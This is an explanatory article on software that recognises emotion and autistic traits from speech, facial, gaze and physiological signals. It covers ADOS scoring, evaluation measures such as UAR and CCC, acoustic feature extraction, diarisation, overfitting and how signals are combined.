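# Recognising emotion and social behaviour in autistic people from speech, face and body signals

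## Autism, emotional expression and what the machines are asked to do

Researchers and product developers use software to recognise emotion and social behaviour in autism from recordings of people's voices, faces and movements. Some systems estimate what an autistic person feels. Others estimate whether someone is autistic, or how strong their autistic traits are, and a few name other people's emotions for an autistic user. *Sensor-Based Technology for Social Information Processing in Autism* (Kowallik and Schweinberger, 2019) reviewed 36 studies from 2009 to 2019 that used sensors for such purposes. Several had ten or fewer participants in each group.

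Autism is a condition of brain development that affects how a person communicates and interacts with others. Autistic people may also repeat certain movements or phrases, find it hard to switch activities, focus closely on details, or react unusually to sounds and other sensations. According to the World Health Organization's *Autism* (2025), about 1 in 127 people worldwide were autistic in 2021, though some well-controlled studies report much higher figures. Some autistic people live independently and others need lifelong care. Their intellectual ability ranges from profound impairment to superior levels. Many autistic people also have epilepsy, depression, anxiety or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

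### How clinicians diagnose autism

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and developmental history, using either the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 or the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Under the DSM-5 a person must meet every criterion for difficulty with social communication, such as trouble with back-and-forth conversation, and at least two criteria for restricted or repetitive behaviour. The previous edition treated delayed language as a key criterion. The DSM-5 dropped it in 2013, so a fluent speaker with a large vocabulary can qualify. The clinician also assigns a level from 1 to 3 according to how much support the person needs.

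The OECD's *Diagnosing autism in children and adolescents* describes the usual route to diagnosis. A parent or paediatrician fills in a short questionnaire, and if the answers suggest autism, the child is referred to one or more specialists. They observe the child, ideally in more than one setting, interview the parents, and assess language and general ability. They also check hearing and vision and look for other conditions that could explain the behaviour or accompany autism. In studies published between 2012 and 2019, the average age at diagnosis was about five, though averages in individual studies ranged from under three to nearly twenty. The OECD cites advice from the advocacy group Autism Europe that no diagnosis should rest on a single standardised tool.

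### What the ADOS scores

The best known of those tools, and the most important for machine learning, is the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), now in its second edition (ADOS-2). In a structured session, a trained clinician sets up situations that invite social behaviour and scores what the person does. The schedule has five modules for different ages and language levels, from toddlers to fluent adults. *Speech pattern disorders in verbally fluent individuals with autism spectrum disorder* (Hu, Thrasher and colleagues, 2025) lists the 15 parts of Module 4, which is for fluent adolescents and adults. They include telling a story from a picture book, explaining a cartoon strip, taking a break, and talking about work, friendship, loneliness and plans for the future.

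The clinician scores separate items. *Sex-Related Measurement Bias in Autism Spectrum Disorder Symptoms* lists those for younger children, which include unusual eye contact, facial expressions directed to others, shared enjoyment, gestures, response to the child's name, and intonation. A score of 0 means that the clinician saw nothing typical of autism, and higher scores mean more marked differences. On the Module 4 speech item, speech with varied intonation, reasonable volume and regular rhythm gets 0, while clearly abnormal speech, for instance halting, jerky or markedly toneless, gets 2. A score of 1 covers intonation that is "rather flat or exaggerated", so two people whose voices depart from the average in opposite directions can receive the same score, and a model trained to reproduce that score has to treat them as alike.

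Scores on selected items are added to give a total. In *Reliably quantifying the severity of social symptoms in children with autism*, Eni, Ilan and colleagues give the ranges as 0 to 22 for social affect (the social and communicative items), 0 to 8 for restricted and repetitive behaviour, and 0 to 30 overall. Clinicians often convert these raw totals to a severity scale that runs to 10. *Examining the Link Between Social Affect and Visual Exploration of Cute Stimuli* defines 1–2 as minimal or no evidence of autism, 3–4 as low severity, 5–7 as moderate and 8–10 as high. Only four items count towards the repetitive-behaviour score, and as *Investigating Autism-Related Symptoms in Children with Prader-Willi Syndrome* points out, a score of 1 on any one of them is enough to raise that severity rating from the bottom of the scale to 5.

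"Severity" here means how many autistic behaviours a clinician saw in one session and how marked they were. It differs from the DSM-5 level, which describes how much support a person needs. The social score sums eye contact, joint attention, conversation and other behaviours, and *Quantifying the social symptoms of autism using motion capture* notes that two children with identical totals may have different difficulties. Spoken language also affects the scoring. *Bias in measurement of autism symptoms by spoken language level* analysed 1,196 minimally speaking children and found that five of the 18 items worked differently depending on how much language the child had.

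### How much autistic people differ

Between 25 and 30 per cent of autistic children remain minimally speaking throughout childhood, which Eni and colleagues define as using fewer than 50 words. Among those who do speak, some echo other people's phrases, mix up pronouns or take fewer turns in conversation. Several studies have found that autistic children speak on average at a higher and more variable pitch than non-autistic children, although the common picture is of a flat, mechanical voice. Some autistic people's speech is unremarkable, which averages can hide. Of the 33 fluent autistic participants studied by Hu and colleagues, 14 scored 0 on the ADOS speech item.

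Facial expression overlaps between groups in the same way. In a Dutch study, *The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, Module 4*, 10 of 38 autistic adults scored 0 on the facial expression item, while 5 of 21 adults in the comparison group without a diagnosis scored 1. Adults with schizophrenia scored much like the autistic group, with 14 of 18 scoring 1 or 2. How expressive a person's face is therefore provides only weak evidence for or against autism.

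Sensor studies have produced mixed findings on how emotional expression differs in autistic people. Kowallik and Schweinberger describe one comparison of eight autistic and eight non-autistic participants in which the autistic group's expressions were equally intense but less symmetrical. Another, with ten in each group, found weaker facial movements in the autistic group. A much larger project used phone cameras to film 1,756 toddlers, and those with a higher likelihood of autism showed neutral expressions more often and positive ones less often. In a study of 17 autistic boys and 16 autistic girls, the girls gestured more vividly during two ADOS tasks. The researchers suggested that this difference may lead clinicians to miss autism in girls, and software trained mostly on boys could make the same error.

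### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Before software can recognise an emotion, someone must choose whether to represent it as a category, such as happiness, anger or fear, or as a position on continuous scales. The scales are most often valence (how positive or negative the emotion is) and arousal (how calm or excited). Contentment, for example, is positive and calm. Categories are easier to explain to a user. Scales can follow gradual change and do not force the rater to pick one category for an ambiguous moment, but they blur some differences. Anger and fear lie close together on them because both are negative and highly aroused.

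*Evaluating the Impact of Voice Activity Detection on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) shows how researchers produce such a scale. Five raters watched recordings of autistic children and moved a joystick up or down as the child seemed more or less positive, then did the same for arousal. A computer read the joystick's position 50 times a second. The researchers merged the five curves, giving more weight to raters who agreed with the others, and averaged the result to one value per second.

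Those curves record perceived emotion, which is what an observer takes someone to feel. Felt emotion is the person's own state, and expressed emotion is whatever part of it reaches the voice, face or body. The three can differ in anyone. For example, a boy who finds a noisy classroom unbearable may sit still with a blank face. He feels distress but expresses little of it, and a visitor perceives calm. A parent or teacher wants to know about the distress, but a microphone or camera picks up only the expression, and the label usually comes from an observer like the visitor. Software that matched the visitor's label perfectly would therefore miss the boy's distress.

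In acted recordings, researchers may ask someone to say a sentence angrily and then label it as angry, even though the speaker may not feel angry. How well observers judge autistic people's feelings is a separate and disputed question.

### Four tasks

The first task is to recognise an autistic person's emotion. The joystick study used about 17 hours of audio from 25 autistic children, some of whom worked with a robot. The researchers trained a model on this audio to predict the raters' valence and arousal curves, which change from second to second.

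A second task is to classify a person as autistic or non-autistic. Schuller, Steidl and colleagues (2013), in *The INTERSPEECH 2013 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge*, set up a competition in which research teams worked on the same recordings, and one part of it was to diagnose children from their speech. Each child has a single label for the whole recording. Luo, Yin and Dai (2026), in *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, divide the clinical task into screening a population, sorting children by likelihood, assisting a clinician and making a definitive diagnosis. They rate the evidence for voice-based detection as preliminary and the evidence for systems that combine several kinds of signal as exploratory.

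Scoring the severity of traits is a third task. Eni and colleagues built a program called ASDSpeech, which estimates ADOS-2 totals from the sound of a child's voice. They had recordings of 197 children, all diagnosed with autism, and trained the program on 136 of the children and tested it on the other 61.

In the fourth task, the camera points at other people rather than at the autistic person. Superpower Glass, which runs on Google's Glass headset and a phone, analyses the faces of people whom an autistic child is looking at. It tells the child which of eight states it has detected: happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, surprise, fear, contempt or neutral, according to Physician's Weekly. The design is based on the assumption that the wearer needs help reading faces. Many autistic people report or show this difficulty, but the research findings are more mixed than the products suggest. For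 voices, *Intact Neural and Behavioral Processing of Vocal Emotional Expressions* cites several studies in which autistic participants recognised emotion as well as non-autistic participants, or better.

Success at one of these tasks is no evidence of success at another, because the people recorded, the labels and the comparisons all differ. The ASDSpeech data, for example, include no non-autistic children, so even a perfect score would not show whether it could tell autistic and non-autistic children apart. Hu and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 86 per cent in separating recordings of people with an unusual ADOS speech score from recordings of people without one. All their participants were autistic, so this figure does not measure accuracy in detecting autism.

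A model that can diagnose autism can't necessarily recognise emotion in autistic people. A diagnostic classifier can succeed by using any stable difference between two groups, including the room in which researchers recorded them, but a stable difference carries no information about a mood that comes and goes. A model that recognises emotion in non-autistic voices won't necessarily recognise it in autistic voices either. Kowallik and Schweinberger report on a study of children's emotional speech in three languages, with 7 to 11 children in each group, in which software classified the autistic children's emotions rather poorly, especially anger in Swedish and English and fear in Hebrew. A habitually flat voice may help a model detect autism but mislead it about emotion, if it has learned from other speakers that flatness means boredom or sadness.

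### How researchers measure success

Most measures for a yes-or-no task are calculated from four counts. The table shows invented counts for a model that classifies 200 people, 20 of whom are autistic.

| | Model answers "autistic" | Model answers "non-autistic" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 12 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
| Non-autistic | 18 false positives (FP) | 162 true negatives (TN) | 180 |

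From these counts follow:

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 174 / 200 = 87%.
- Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, the share of autistic people whom the model finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 12 / 20 = 60%.
- Specificity, the share of non-autistic people whom it correctly clears: TN / (TN + FP) = 162 / 180 = 90%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value in medicine, the share of flagged people who are autistic: TP / (TP + FP) = 12 / 30 = 40%.
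- F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.48.
- Unweighted average recall (UAR), the recall of each class, added up and divided by the number of classes: (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%.

A rule that calls everyone non-autistic would identify none of the autistic people, yet it would be right about 180 people out of 200. That is an accuracy of 90 per cent, three points higher than the model's. Its recall would be 0 for autistic people and 100 per cent for non-autistic people. UAR is the average of the two, so it would be 50 per cent, the same as for a coin toss.

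The same problem arises with emotions, since most recorded speech is neutral and fear or disgust is rare. The survey *Deep Emotion Recognition in Textual Conversations* (2022) reports class imbalances from 1:3 to 1:1156 in datasets of written conversation. For this reason *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a competition in disguising speakers' voices while keeping their emotion audible, scores emotion by UAR over four classes, where guessing gives 25 per cent. UAR can be high even when many of the people a model flags are flagged wrongly, so the survey advises reading recall together with precision. The model in the table reaches a UAR of 75 per cent, although 18 of the 30 people it flags are not autistic.

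Papers name these measures inconsistently. *MERaLiON-SER* (2025) follows common usage in treating "balanced accuracy" as another name for UAR. But *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) uses "unweighted accuracy" to mean the overall share of right answers, while *Speech Emotion Recognition Via CNN-Transformer and Multidimensional Attention Mechanism* (2024) uses it to mean the average over classes. For the table above, the first definition gives 87 per cent and the second 75.

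Precision also depends on the proportion of autistic people among those tested. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but in a group of 100 autistic and 100 non-autistic people, the model would flag 60 autistic and 10 non-autistic people, and its precision would rise from 40 to 86 per cent. Many studies recruit groups of equal size, so their precision is a poor guide to the precision to expect in a clinic or a school.

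Most tests yield a score, and someone must choose the cut-off, which means trading sensitivity against specificity. The ADOS-2 has two cut-offs. Golden, Sideridis and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Common Autism Diagnostic Instruments for Early School-Aged Children*, compared both with a psychologist's overall diagnosis. The broader cut-off had a sensitivity of 96.2 per cent and a specificity of 97.5 per cent. The stricter one missed more autistic children, with a sensitivity of 82.0 per cent, but produced no false positives. These figures overstate the ADOS-2's accuracy, because the psychologist used its results in making the diagnosis. Kılıncel, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Module-specific diagnostic accuracy of ADOS-2 in real-world clinical referral populations*, pooled six studies from ordinary clinics and found lower accuracy, with a sensitivity of 88 per cent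 and a specificity of 74 per cent. For fluent adults, specificity fell to 63 per cent. A model that reproduced ADOS classifications perfectly would also reproduce these errors.

Researchers can judge a test without choosing a single cut-off by plotting its sensitivity against its false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible cut-off. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The pooled AUC in the review by Kılıncel and colleagues was 0.86.

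None of this suits a valence curve, where there are no right and wrong answers to count. For curves, researchers use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between prediction and label, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations (how widely each varies), and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. Correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the labels. CCC also drops when the predictions are too high or too low on average, or when they vary more or less than the labels. Suppose the labels are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the predictions are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.5 because every prediction is two points too high.

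In the joystick study, the best CCC for emotion was 0.263, which is low. The study's AUC of 0.850 is for a separate component that only detects whether anyone is making a vocal sound. For ASDSpeech, Eni and colleagues found correlations of 0.544 and 0.605 between estimated and actual ADOS-2 totals at two assessments one to two years apart. The Transmitter's *AI tool estimates social ability by analyzing speech* reported this as "up to 60 percent accuracy", but a correlation is not the percentage of estimates that are correct. The square of 0.605 is 0.37, so a straight line through the program's estimates accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the children's scores.

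## How recordings become features and predictions

Software must convert a recording into numbers before a speech model can use it. Suppose a seven-year-old autistic boy is sitting with a researcher and a small robot. The researcher asks, "Do you want the train?" and the boy answers, "Want the train." The system has to turn his 1.2-second answer into a valence score and an arousal score. Software finds his voice in the recording, measures it, summarises the measurements and passes the summary to a trained model. An error at any step affects all the later ones.

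### Finding the child's voice

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. For *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, Kakouros and Myllylä (2026) recorded Finnish and French children with head-mounted microphones at 44,100 measurements a second. At that rate, the boy's answer becomes 52,920 numbers. A head-mounted microphone stays at the same distance from the mouth, but a child who is sensitive to touch may refuse to wear one. If the microphone is on a table and the boy moves from one metre away to two, the recorded level of his voice falls by about 6 decibels in open space, and background noise makes up more of the recording. A model that associates quiet speech with low arousal could then rate him as calmer just because he moved away.

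Researchers may also exclude people whose recordings are poor. Asgari, Chen and Fombonne (2021), in *Quantifying Voice Characteristics for Detecting Autism*, left out 14 of 104 autistic participants because of poor sound quality but kept all 28 non-autistic ones.

Software can filter out some noise, but it may also remove the slight roughness or breathiness that later steps measure. In *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Shrestha, Dympep and colleagues (2026) tried noise removal on home recordings of seven autistic children who played number games with a robot, but used the original sound in the end, partly to avoid altering the voices.

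The next step, voice activity detection, separates speech from silence and other sounds. Simple detectors pick out loud stretches. The one in *Evaluating the Impact of Voice Activity Detection on Speech Emotion Recognition*, the joystick study, is a neural network that produces a confidence value every 10 milliseconds. The researchers kept a second of audio if at least a quarter of its values passed a threshold. This rule can discard a "no" lasting 0.2 seconds even when the detector makes no mistake, because the word fills only a fifth of the second. Such losses matter because the children's voices took up only about 13 per cent of the 17 hours.

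The detector may find the researcher and the robot as well as the boy. Diarisation, the task of working out who spoke when, is meant to separate them. A typical program converts short stretches of speech into lists of numbers that describe the voice, then groups similar lists together. Researchers measure its mistakes with the diarisation error rate:

Error rate = (missed speech + false detections + speech given to the wrong speaker) / total speech time

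Shrestha and colleagues obtained an error rate of about 30 per cent with Pyannote, a widely used program. Most of the error came from assigning speech to the wrong speaker. Two people who labelled some of the same recordings by hand differed by 10 per cent. The researchers rejected another program because it did not adequately distinguish the children from the robot.

Developers train most speaker diarization tools, which work out who is speaking when, mainly on adult speech. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization in Child-Adult Dyadic Interactions*, compared several on 73 recordings of minimally speaking autistic children with a parent. One of them, Pyannote, had an error rate of 34.9 per cent as supplied and 27.2 per cent after further training on recordings of this kind. A system built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model,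 reached 15.6 per cent. A smaller Whisper system stayed below 20 per cent after training on only about two hours of labelled recordings, so a clinic or laboratory could plausibly adapt one to its own sessions.

When two people talk at once, their voices mix and the later measurements describe neither of them. Shrestha and colleagues therefore discarded overlapping speech, as did Kakouros and Myllylä. For one child in the robot study, only 757 short clips of the child's own voice remained, compared with 13,355 clips of the undivided sound. Kakouros and Myllylä also split the speech at pauses of at least 200 milliseconds and discarded pieces containing only wordless sounds. Discarding these sounds removes little of a fluent child's speech, but it may remove most of what can be analysed for a minimally speaking child.

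Some systems use the words as well as the voice, but echolalia, the repetition of other people's words, can make the words hard to interpret. The boy's "Want the train" could be a request or an echo of the question, and nobody can tell which from a transcript that doesn't show who said what. If an echo also copies the adult's intonation, its pitch reveals little about the boy's mood.

*Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models* (Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could reproduce expert scores for stereotyped and echoed speech. It used 163 recordings of play sessions with 38 children, seven of whom were autistic. The best unweighted average recall (UAR) was 26.3 per cent with speaker labels in the transcript and 20.8 per cent without them, where guessing would give 16.7 per cent. In one case the speech recogniser turned "A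 cookie!" into "I'm cookie", and the language model treated the phrase as an unusual way for the child to refer to themselves.

### Measuring pitch and voice quality

Once the software has isolated the boy's answer, it takes measurements from short, overlapping windows called frames. openSMILE, a free program used in many of these studies, can calculate a standard feature set called eGeMAPS. *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research* (Eyben, Scherer and colleagues, 2016) specifies windows of 60 milliseconds for pitch and 20 milliseconds for most other measurements. Each window starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one, so 1.2 seconds of speech gives about 120 sets of these measurements, which are called low-level descriptors.

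Pitch here means fundamental frequency, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close. If one cycle (a pitch period) lasts T seconds, the fundamental frequency is 1/T hertz. Vowels have a pitch, but a sound like "s" has none because the vocal folds do not vibrate.

Take five successive periods from the boy's vowel, with invented lengths of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 milliseconds:

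- Mean pitch: the five frequencies are 250.0, 243.9, 256.4, 250.0 and 250.0 hertz, and their average is 250.1 hertz.
- Pitch range in semitones: 12 × log₂(highest frequency / lowest frequency) = 12 × log₂(256.4 / 243.9) = 0.87.
- Jitter, the average change from one period to the next divided by the average period: the changes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 milliseconds, so jitter is 0.1 / 4.0 = 2.5 per cent.

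If the periods were instead 4.1, 4.05, 4.0, 3.95 and 3.9 milliseconds, the mean pitch and the range would be the same, but jitter would halve to 1.25 per cent because the pitch would rise smoothly instead of wobbling. The range over a whole utterance is usually much wider than in these five periods. Semitones allow high and low voices to be compared, because a rise from 100 to 150 hertz and one from 300 to 450 hertz are both about seven semitones.

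The most common pitch error is an octave error, in which the program reports half or double the true value. A sound that repeats every 4 milliseconds also repeats every 8, so a program may report 125 hertz instead of 250. A single octave error adds 12 semitones to a pitch range calculated from the highest and lowest values. eGeMAPS reduces the effect of these errors by measuring the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles and by choosing a smooth path through the possible pitch values. It also restricts pitch to between 55 and 1,000 hertz and treats anything outside that range as unvoiced. A child's squeal above 1,000 hertz would therefore count as having no pitch, and the smoothing might remove some real, sudden jumps in pitch.

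Other descriptors capture the quality of the voice:

- Shimmer is the equivalent of jitter for loudness. For each period, the program measures the difference A between the highest and lowest points of the sound wave. Shimmer is the average change in A from one period to the next, divided by the average A.
- The harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) compares the part of the sound that repeats regularly with the part that does not. If R is the share that repeats from one period to the next, HNR = 10 × log₁₀(R / (1 − R)) decibels. A share of 99 per cent gives about 20 decibels and a share of 50 per cent gives 0. Breathy voices have a low HNR, but so do clear voices in a noisy room.
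- Spectral slope describes how quickly energy falls off towards higher frequencies. The program fits a straight line to the logarithm of the energy within a band, such as 500 to 1,500 hertz, and takes the line's slope. Tense or loud voices tend to keep more energy at high frequencies.
- Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) describe the overall shape of the spectrum. The program adds up the energy E in 26 bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wider at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. It then compares the logarithms of these energies with a series of waves. Apart from a scaling factor, coefficient number k is the sum over all bands b of log(E_b) × cos(πk(b − 0.5) / 26).

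The first MFCC mainly reflects the balance between low and high frequencies, and later ones capture finer detail. eGeMAPS includes only the first four, because the finer detail probably depends more on which speech sound someone is making than on how they feel. eGeMAPS also includes loudness and measurements of the formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another.

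### Summarising an utterance

One utterance may yield 120 frames and the next 300, but most simple models need an input of fixed length. openSMILE therefore reduces each descriptor to statistics called functionals. SIGMM Records' *openSMILE* lists the available types, which include averages, extremes, percentiles, fitted lines and segment durations. For the boy's pitch, the eGeMAPS statistics include the average, several percentiles and how steeply the pitch rises and falls.

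The designers of the larger ComParE set instead combined many descriptors with many statistics and left the model to find the useful combinations. Eyben and colleagues compared the two sets on five collections of emotional speech from actors, opera singers, talk-show guests and people listening to a product presentation. The models classified arousal as high or low and valence as positive or negative, so guessing would give a UAR of 50 per cent.

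| | eGeMAPS | ComParE |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level descriptors | 25 | 130, including rates of change |
| Features per utterance | 88 | 6,373 |
| Selection | Experts chose features with a known link to voice or emotion | Systematic combination of descriptors and statistics |
| Average UAR for arousal | 79.7% | 78.0% |
| Average UAR for valence | 66.4% | 67.2% |

On average, the extra 6,285 features barely improved results. They helped more with finer distinctions. On a set of seven acted emotions, ComParE reached 86.0 per cent and eGeMAPS 81.1 per cent. With eGeMAPS, a researcher can check what a prediction depends on, such as average loudness, which is hardly possible with ComParE's thousands of overlapping features.

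Two programs can use the same name for a feature but measure it differently. Chowdhury and Romero (2025), in *Can We Trust Machine Learning?*, ran openSMILE and Praat, another free speech program, on the same ADOS-2 recordings of 14 autistic and 15 non-autistic adolescents. The programs' values for mean pitch differed by 157 on average. Much of this gap may be due to units, since eGeMAPS gives pitch in semitones above 27.5 hertz, Praat normally uses hertz, and the paper mentions no conversion. For example, a voice at 190 hertz is about 33.5 on the semitone scale, a numerical difference of 156.5.

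Average speech rate was 5.8 syllables a second with openSMILE and 54.1 with Praat, a gap that different units can't explain. Adults normally produce between four and six. Chowdhury and Romero suggest that silent or cut-off clips from the automatic speaker separation distorted Praat's syllable count. The openSMILE figure is also a rough estimate, because the researchers counted voiced stretches and assumed 1.5 words in each. When participants retold a cartoon, the autistic and non-autistic groups differed in speech rate according to Praat but not according to openSMILE, a discrepancy that using only one program would not have revealed.

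### From features to a prediction

The 88 features have very different scales, so researchers usually standardise them first by subtracting an average m from each value x and dividing by the standard deviation s, which gives z = (x − m) / s. The choice of average matters for people with unusual voices. Suppose the boy usually speaks at 290 hertz with a standard deviation of 20, while the other children in the training data average 240 with a standard deviation of 30. An utterance at 300 hertz is then two standard deviations above the group's average but only half a standard deviation above his own. If the features are standardised with the group's average, a model that associates high pitch with excitement could misclassify his ordinary voice as excited.

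Standardising each speaker separately, as Eyben and colleagues did, avoids this mistake but requires several recordings of each person. It would be a poor choice for diagnosis because it removes lasting differences between speakers.

A simple classifier multiplies each standardised feature by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₈₈z₈₈ + b

Training finds the weights and the constant b that make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A linear support vector machine works this way, assigning one class to scores above zero and the other to scores below zero. Random forests instead combine many decision trees, each a series of tests such as whether average loudness exceeds some value. The joystick study used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one second to the next. For the boy's answer, it would give one valence or arousal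 value for each second of audio the voice detector had kept.

Shrestha and colleagues trained seven types of model on eGeMAPS features to tell whether a child was engaged with the robot's game. The best three reached AUCs between 0.594 and 0.610, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Separating the speakers raised the AUC slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. For two of the seven children, the caregiver's voice predicted the child's engagement better than the child's own voice. The researchers suggest that some caregivers prompted their children more actively than others. A model given unseparated audio may therefore partly measure the caregiver's behaviour as well as the child's engagement.

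### Too many features for too few speakers

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold for other people. The risk grows with the number of features. In a study with six autistic and six non-autistic speakers, as in Kakouros and Myllylä's Finnish recordings, a feature that is pure noise has a 2 in 924 chance, or about 1 in 460, of separating the groups perfectly. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 speakers have the highest values, and in two of them those six are either all autistic or all non-autistic.

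On average, 88 independent features of this kind would include 0.2 perfect separators, and 6,373 would include about 14. Real features overlap, so these numbers are only a guide. A model can also combine features, which makes the problem worse. With more independent features than speakers, a linear classifier can find weights that fit any assignment of labels, even a random one.

Cutting recordings into more pieces helps less than the number of pieces suggests. Kakouros and Myllylä had 8,212 utterances but only 87 speakers. Two utterances from the same child share that child's voice, age and microphone, so the second adds little information about how autistic children speak. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a model can succeed by recognising the child. To prevent this, Kakouros and Myllylä put all of a speaker's utterances in either the training data or the test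 data.

Researchers can also penalise large weights during training. Asgari and colleagues used a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Such measures reduce overfitting, but researchers can only tell whether they have reduced it enough by testing on new people. Eyben and colleagues note that very large feature sets have tended to do well on the collection used for training and worse on other collections.

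### Learned speech representations

Since about 2020, many researchers have replaced hand-designed features with representations that neural networks learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech. *BabAR* (2026) describes three widely used networks. wav2vec 2.0 learns by picking out the true content of a stretch of speech from among wrong candidates. HuBERT learns to predict which type of sound belongs in a hidden stretch. WavLM does the same, but it also trains on recordings with added disturbance so that it learns to cope with noise. The speech needs no labels because the right answers come from the recordings themselves.

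After training, the network converts new recordings into lists of numbers. WavLM produces a list of 768 numbers, or 1,024 in its large version, every 20 milliseconds, according to *Benchmarking Adult Addressee Classification Across Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Datasets* (2026). The boy's answer becomes about 60 such lists. A researcher can average these lists over time and feed the average to a small classifier, leaving the network unchanged. The researcher can instead continue training the network on the new task (fine-tuning), or add a small number of adjustable weights and train only those. The numbers may capture patterns that no expert thought to define, but none has a plain meaning like "average loudness". Overfitting also remains a risk, because most autism studies have far fewer than 768 speakers.

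The base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, in which adults read fluently into good microphones. *BabAR* names only two networks trained on day-long recordings made around young children. One of them, BabyHuBERT, was trained on 13,000 hours of such recordings in several languages.

In *ChildVox*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such networks on two tasks involving autistic or minimally speaking people, using macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes. The first task was to sort the sounds of minimally speaking autistic children into intelligible speech, unintelligible speech and other vocal sounds. Whisper did best (0.661), followed by BabyHuBERT (0.614) and WavLM (0.603). The second was to sort wordless sounds from minimally speaking children and adults into six categories, such as frustrated, delighted or making a request. BabyHuBERT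 did best (0.446), and Whisper came last of six networks (0.359). Whisper was trained on speech paired with text, which probably helps it tell whether a sound contains words but not classify wordless sounds.

### Signals from the face and body

Recordings from cameras and wearable sensors go through similar steps. Software finds the person, takes a measurement many times a second and summarises the measurements over a period.

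| Signal | What the software measures | Typical features | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Action units, numbered movements of facial muscles; unit 12 raises the corners of the lips | Strength, duration and symmetry of each movement | The person turns away or covers the face |
| Gaze | Direction of the eyes, from infrared reflections or ordinary video | Share of time spent looking at faces, length of each look | The person will not look at the dots used to calibrate the tracker |
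| Head and body movement | Position of the head and joints in each video frame | Speed, amount and rhythm of movement | The software mixes up people who sit close together |
| Skin conductance | How easily the skin conducts a tiny current, which increases with sweating | Slow changes in level, number and size of brief rises | Heat, movement or a loose sensor changes the reading |
| Heart rate | Time between heartbeats | Average rate, variation between beats | Physical activity raises the rate |
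| Turn-taking | Start and end of each person's speech | Delay before replying, length of turns, overlaps | Diarisation gives speech to the wrong person |

Action units describe facial movements, not emotions. Raised lip corners and cheeks often indicate a smile of pleasure, but a second model or a rule has to link those movements to pleasure, and it is usually based on non-autistic faces. Rocking or hand-flapping is just as ambiguous, because the same child may do it both when delighted and when overwhelmed.

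Skin conductance and heart rate can change when someone's face and voice do not, so they could in principle reveal distress that a child does not show. However, they mainly reflect arousal and do not reliably distinguish panic from excitement. A child's heart rate would rise if he were frightened, but also if he ran across the room. Skin conductance also lags behind events by a second or more. Heart rate in beats per minute is 60 divided by the seconds between beats, so an interval of 0.75 seconds gives a rate of 80.

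Turn-taking features need no extra sensor, but any mistakes in separating the speakers carry over into them. Echolalia can also distort them. A boy who immediately repeats each question has short reply times and takes many turns, although he may not be having a conversation in the usual sense.

Labels can introduce further errors. For *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025), researchers filmed 15 autistic children as a humanoid robot called them by name, and extracted about 50,000 images of their faces. They used two existing programs, DeepFace and FER, to label the emotions in these images, then trained a new model on the labels. The new model therefore learns to reproduce the older programs' labels, including any mistakes they make with autistic children's faces. Close agreement with these labels would not show that the model agrees with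 human observers.

### Combining signals

Researchers combine signals hoping that one will make up for the weaknesses of another. In early fusion, they join all the features into one list, for example 88 for the voice, 34 for the face and 6 for the heart, and train a single model on all 128. The model can learn combinations, such as a raised voice with a smile. But the signals must line up in time, and the longer list makes overfitting more likely.

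In late fusion, each signal has its own model and a formula combines their outputs. Suppose the voice model estimates the probability that a boy is distressed at 0.3, the face model at 0.8 and the heart-rate model at 0.6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined estimate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.51. Each part is easy to inspect, but the formula can't capture cases where a smile changes the meaning of a loud voice.

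In learned fusion, a neural network combines the signals. Each signal first passes through its own layers, and later layers learn how much weight to give each one from moment to moment. For example, the network could learn to rely less on the face when the room is dark. Learned fusion needs more training data than a fixed formula, and data from autistic people are scarce.

All three methods have to handle missing data. The joystick study describes this problem as unavoidable in sessions with autistic children, who may leave the camera's view or stay silent for a long time. With early fusion, part of the feature list is then empty and a researcher must fill it, often with zeros or averages. If the features are standardised, zero is the average value, so a silent child would have the same voice features as one speaking in an average voice. An extra feature that marks the missing data can prevent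 this confusion.

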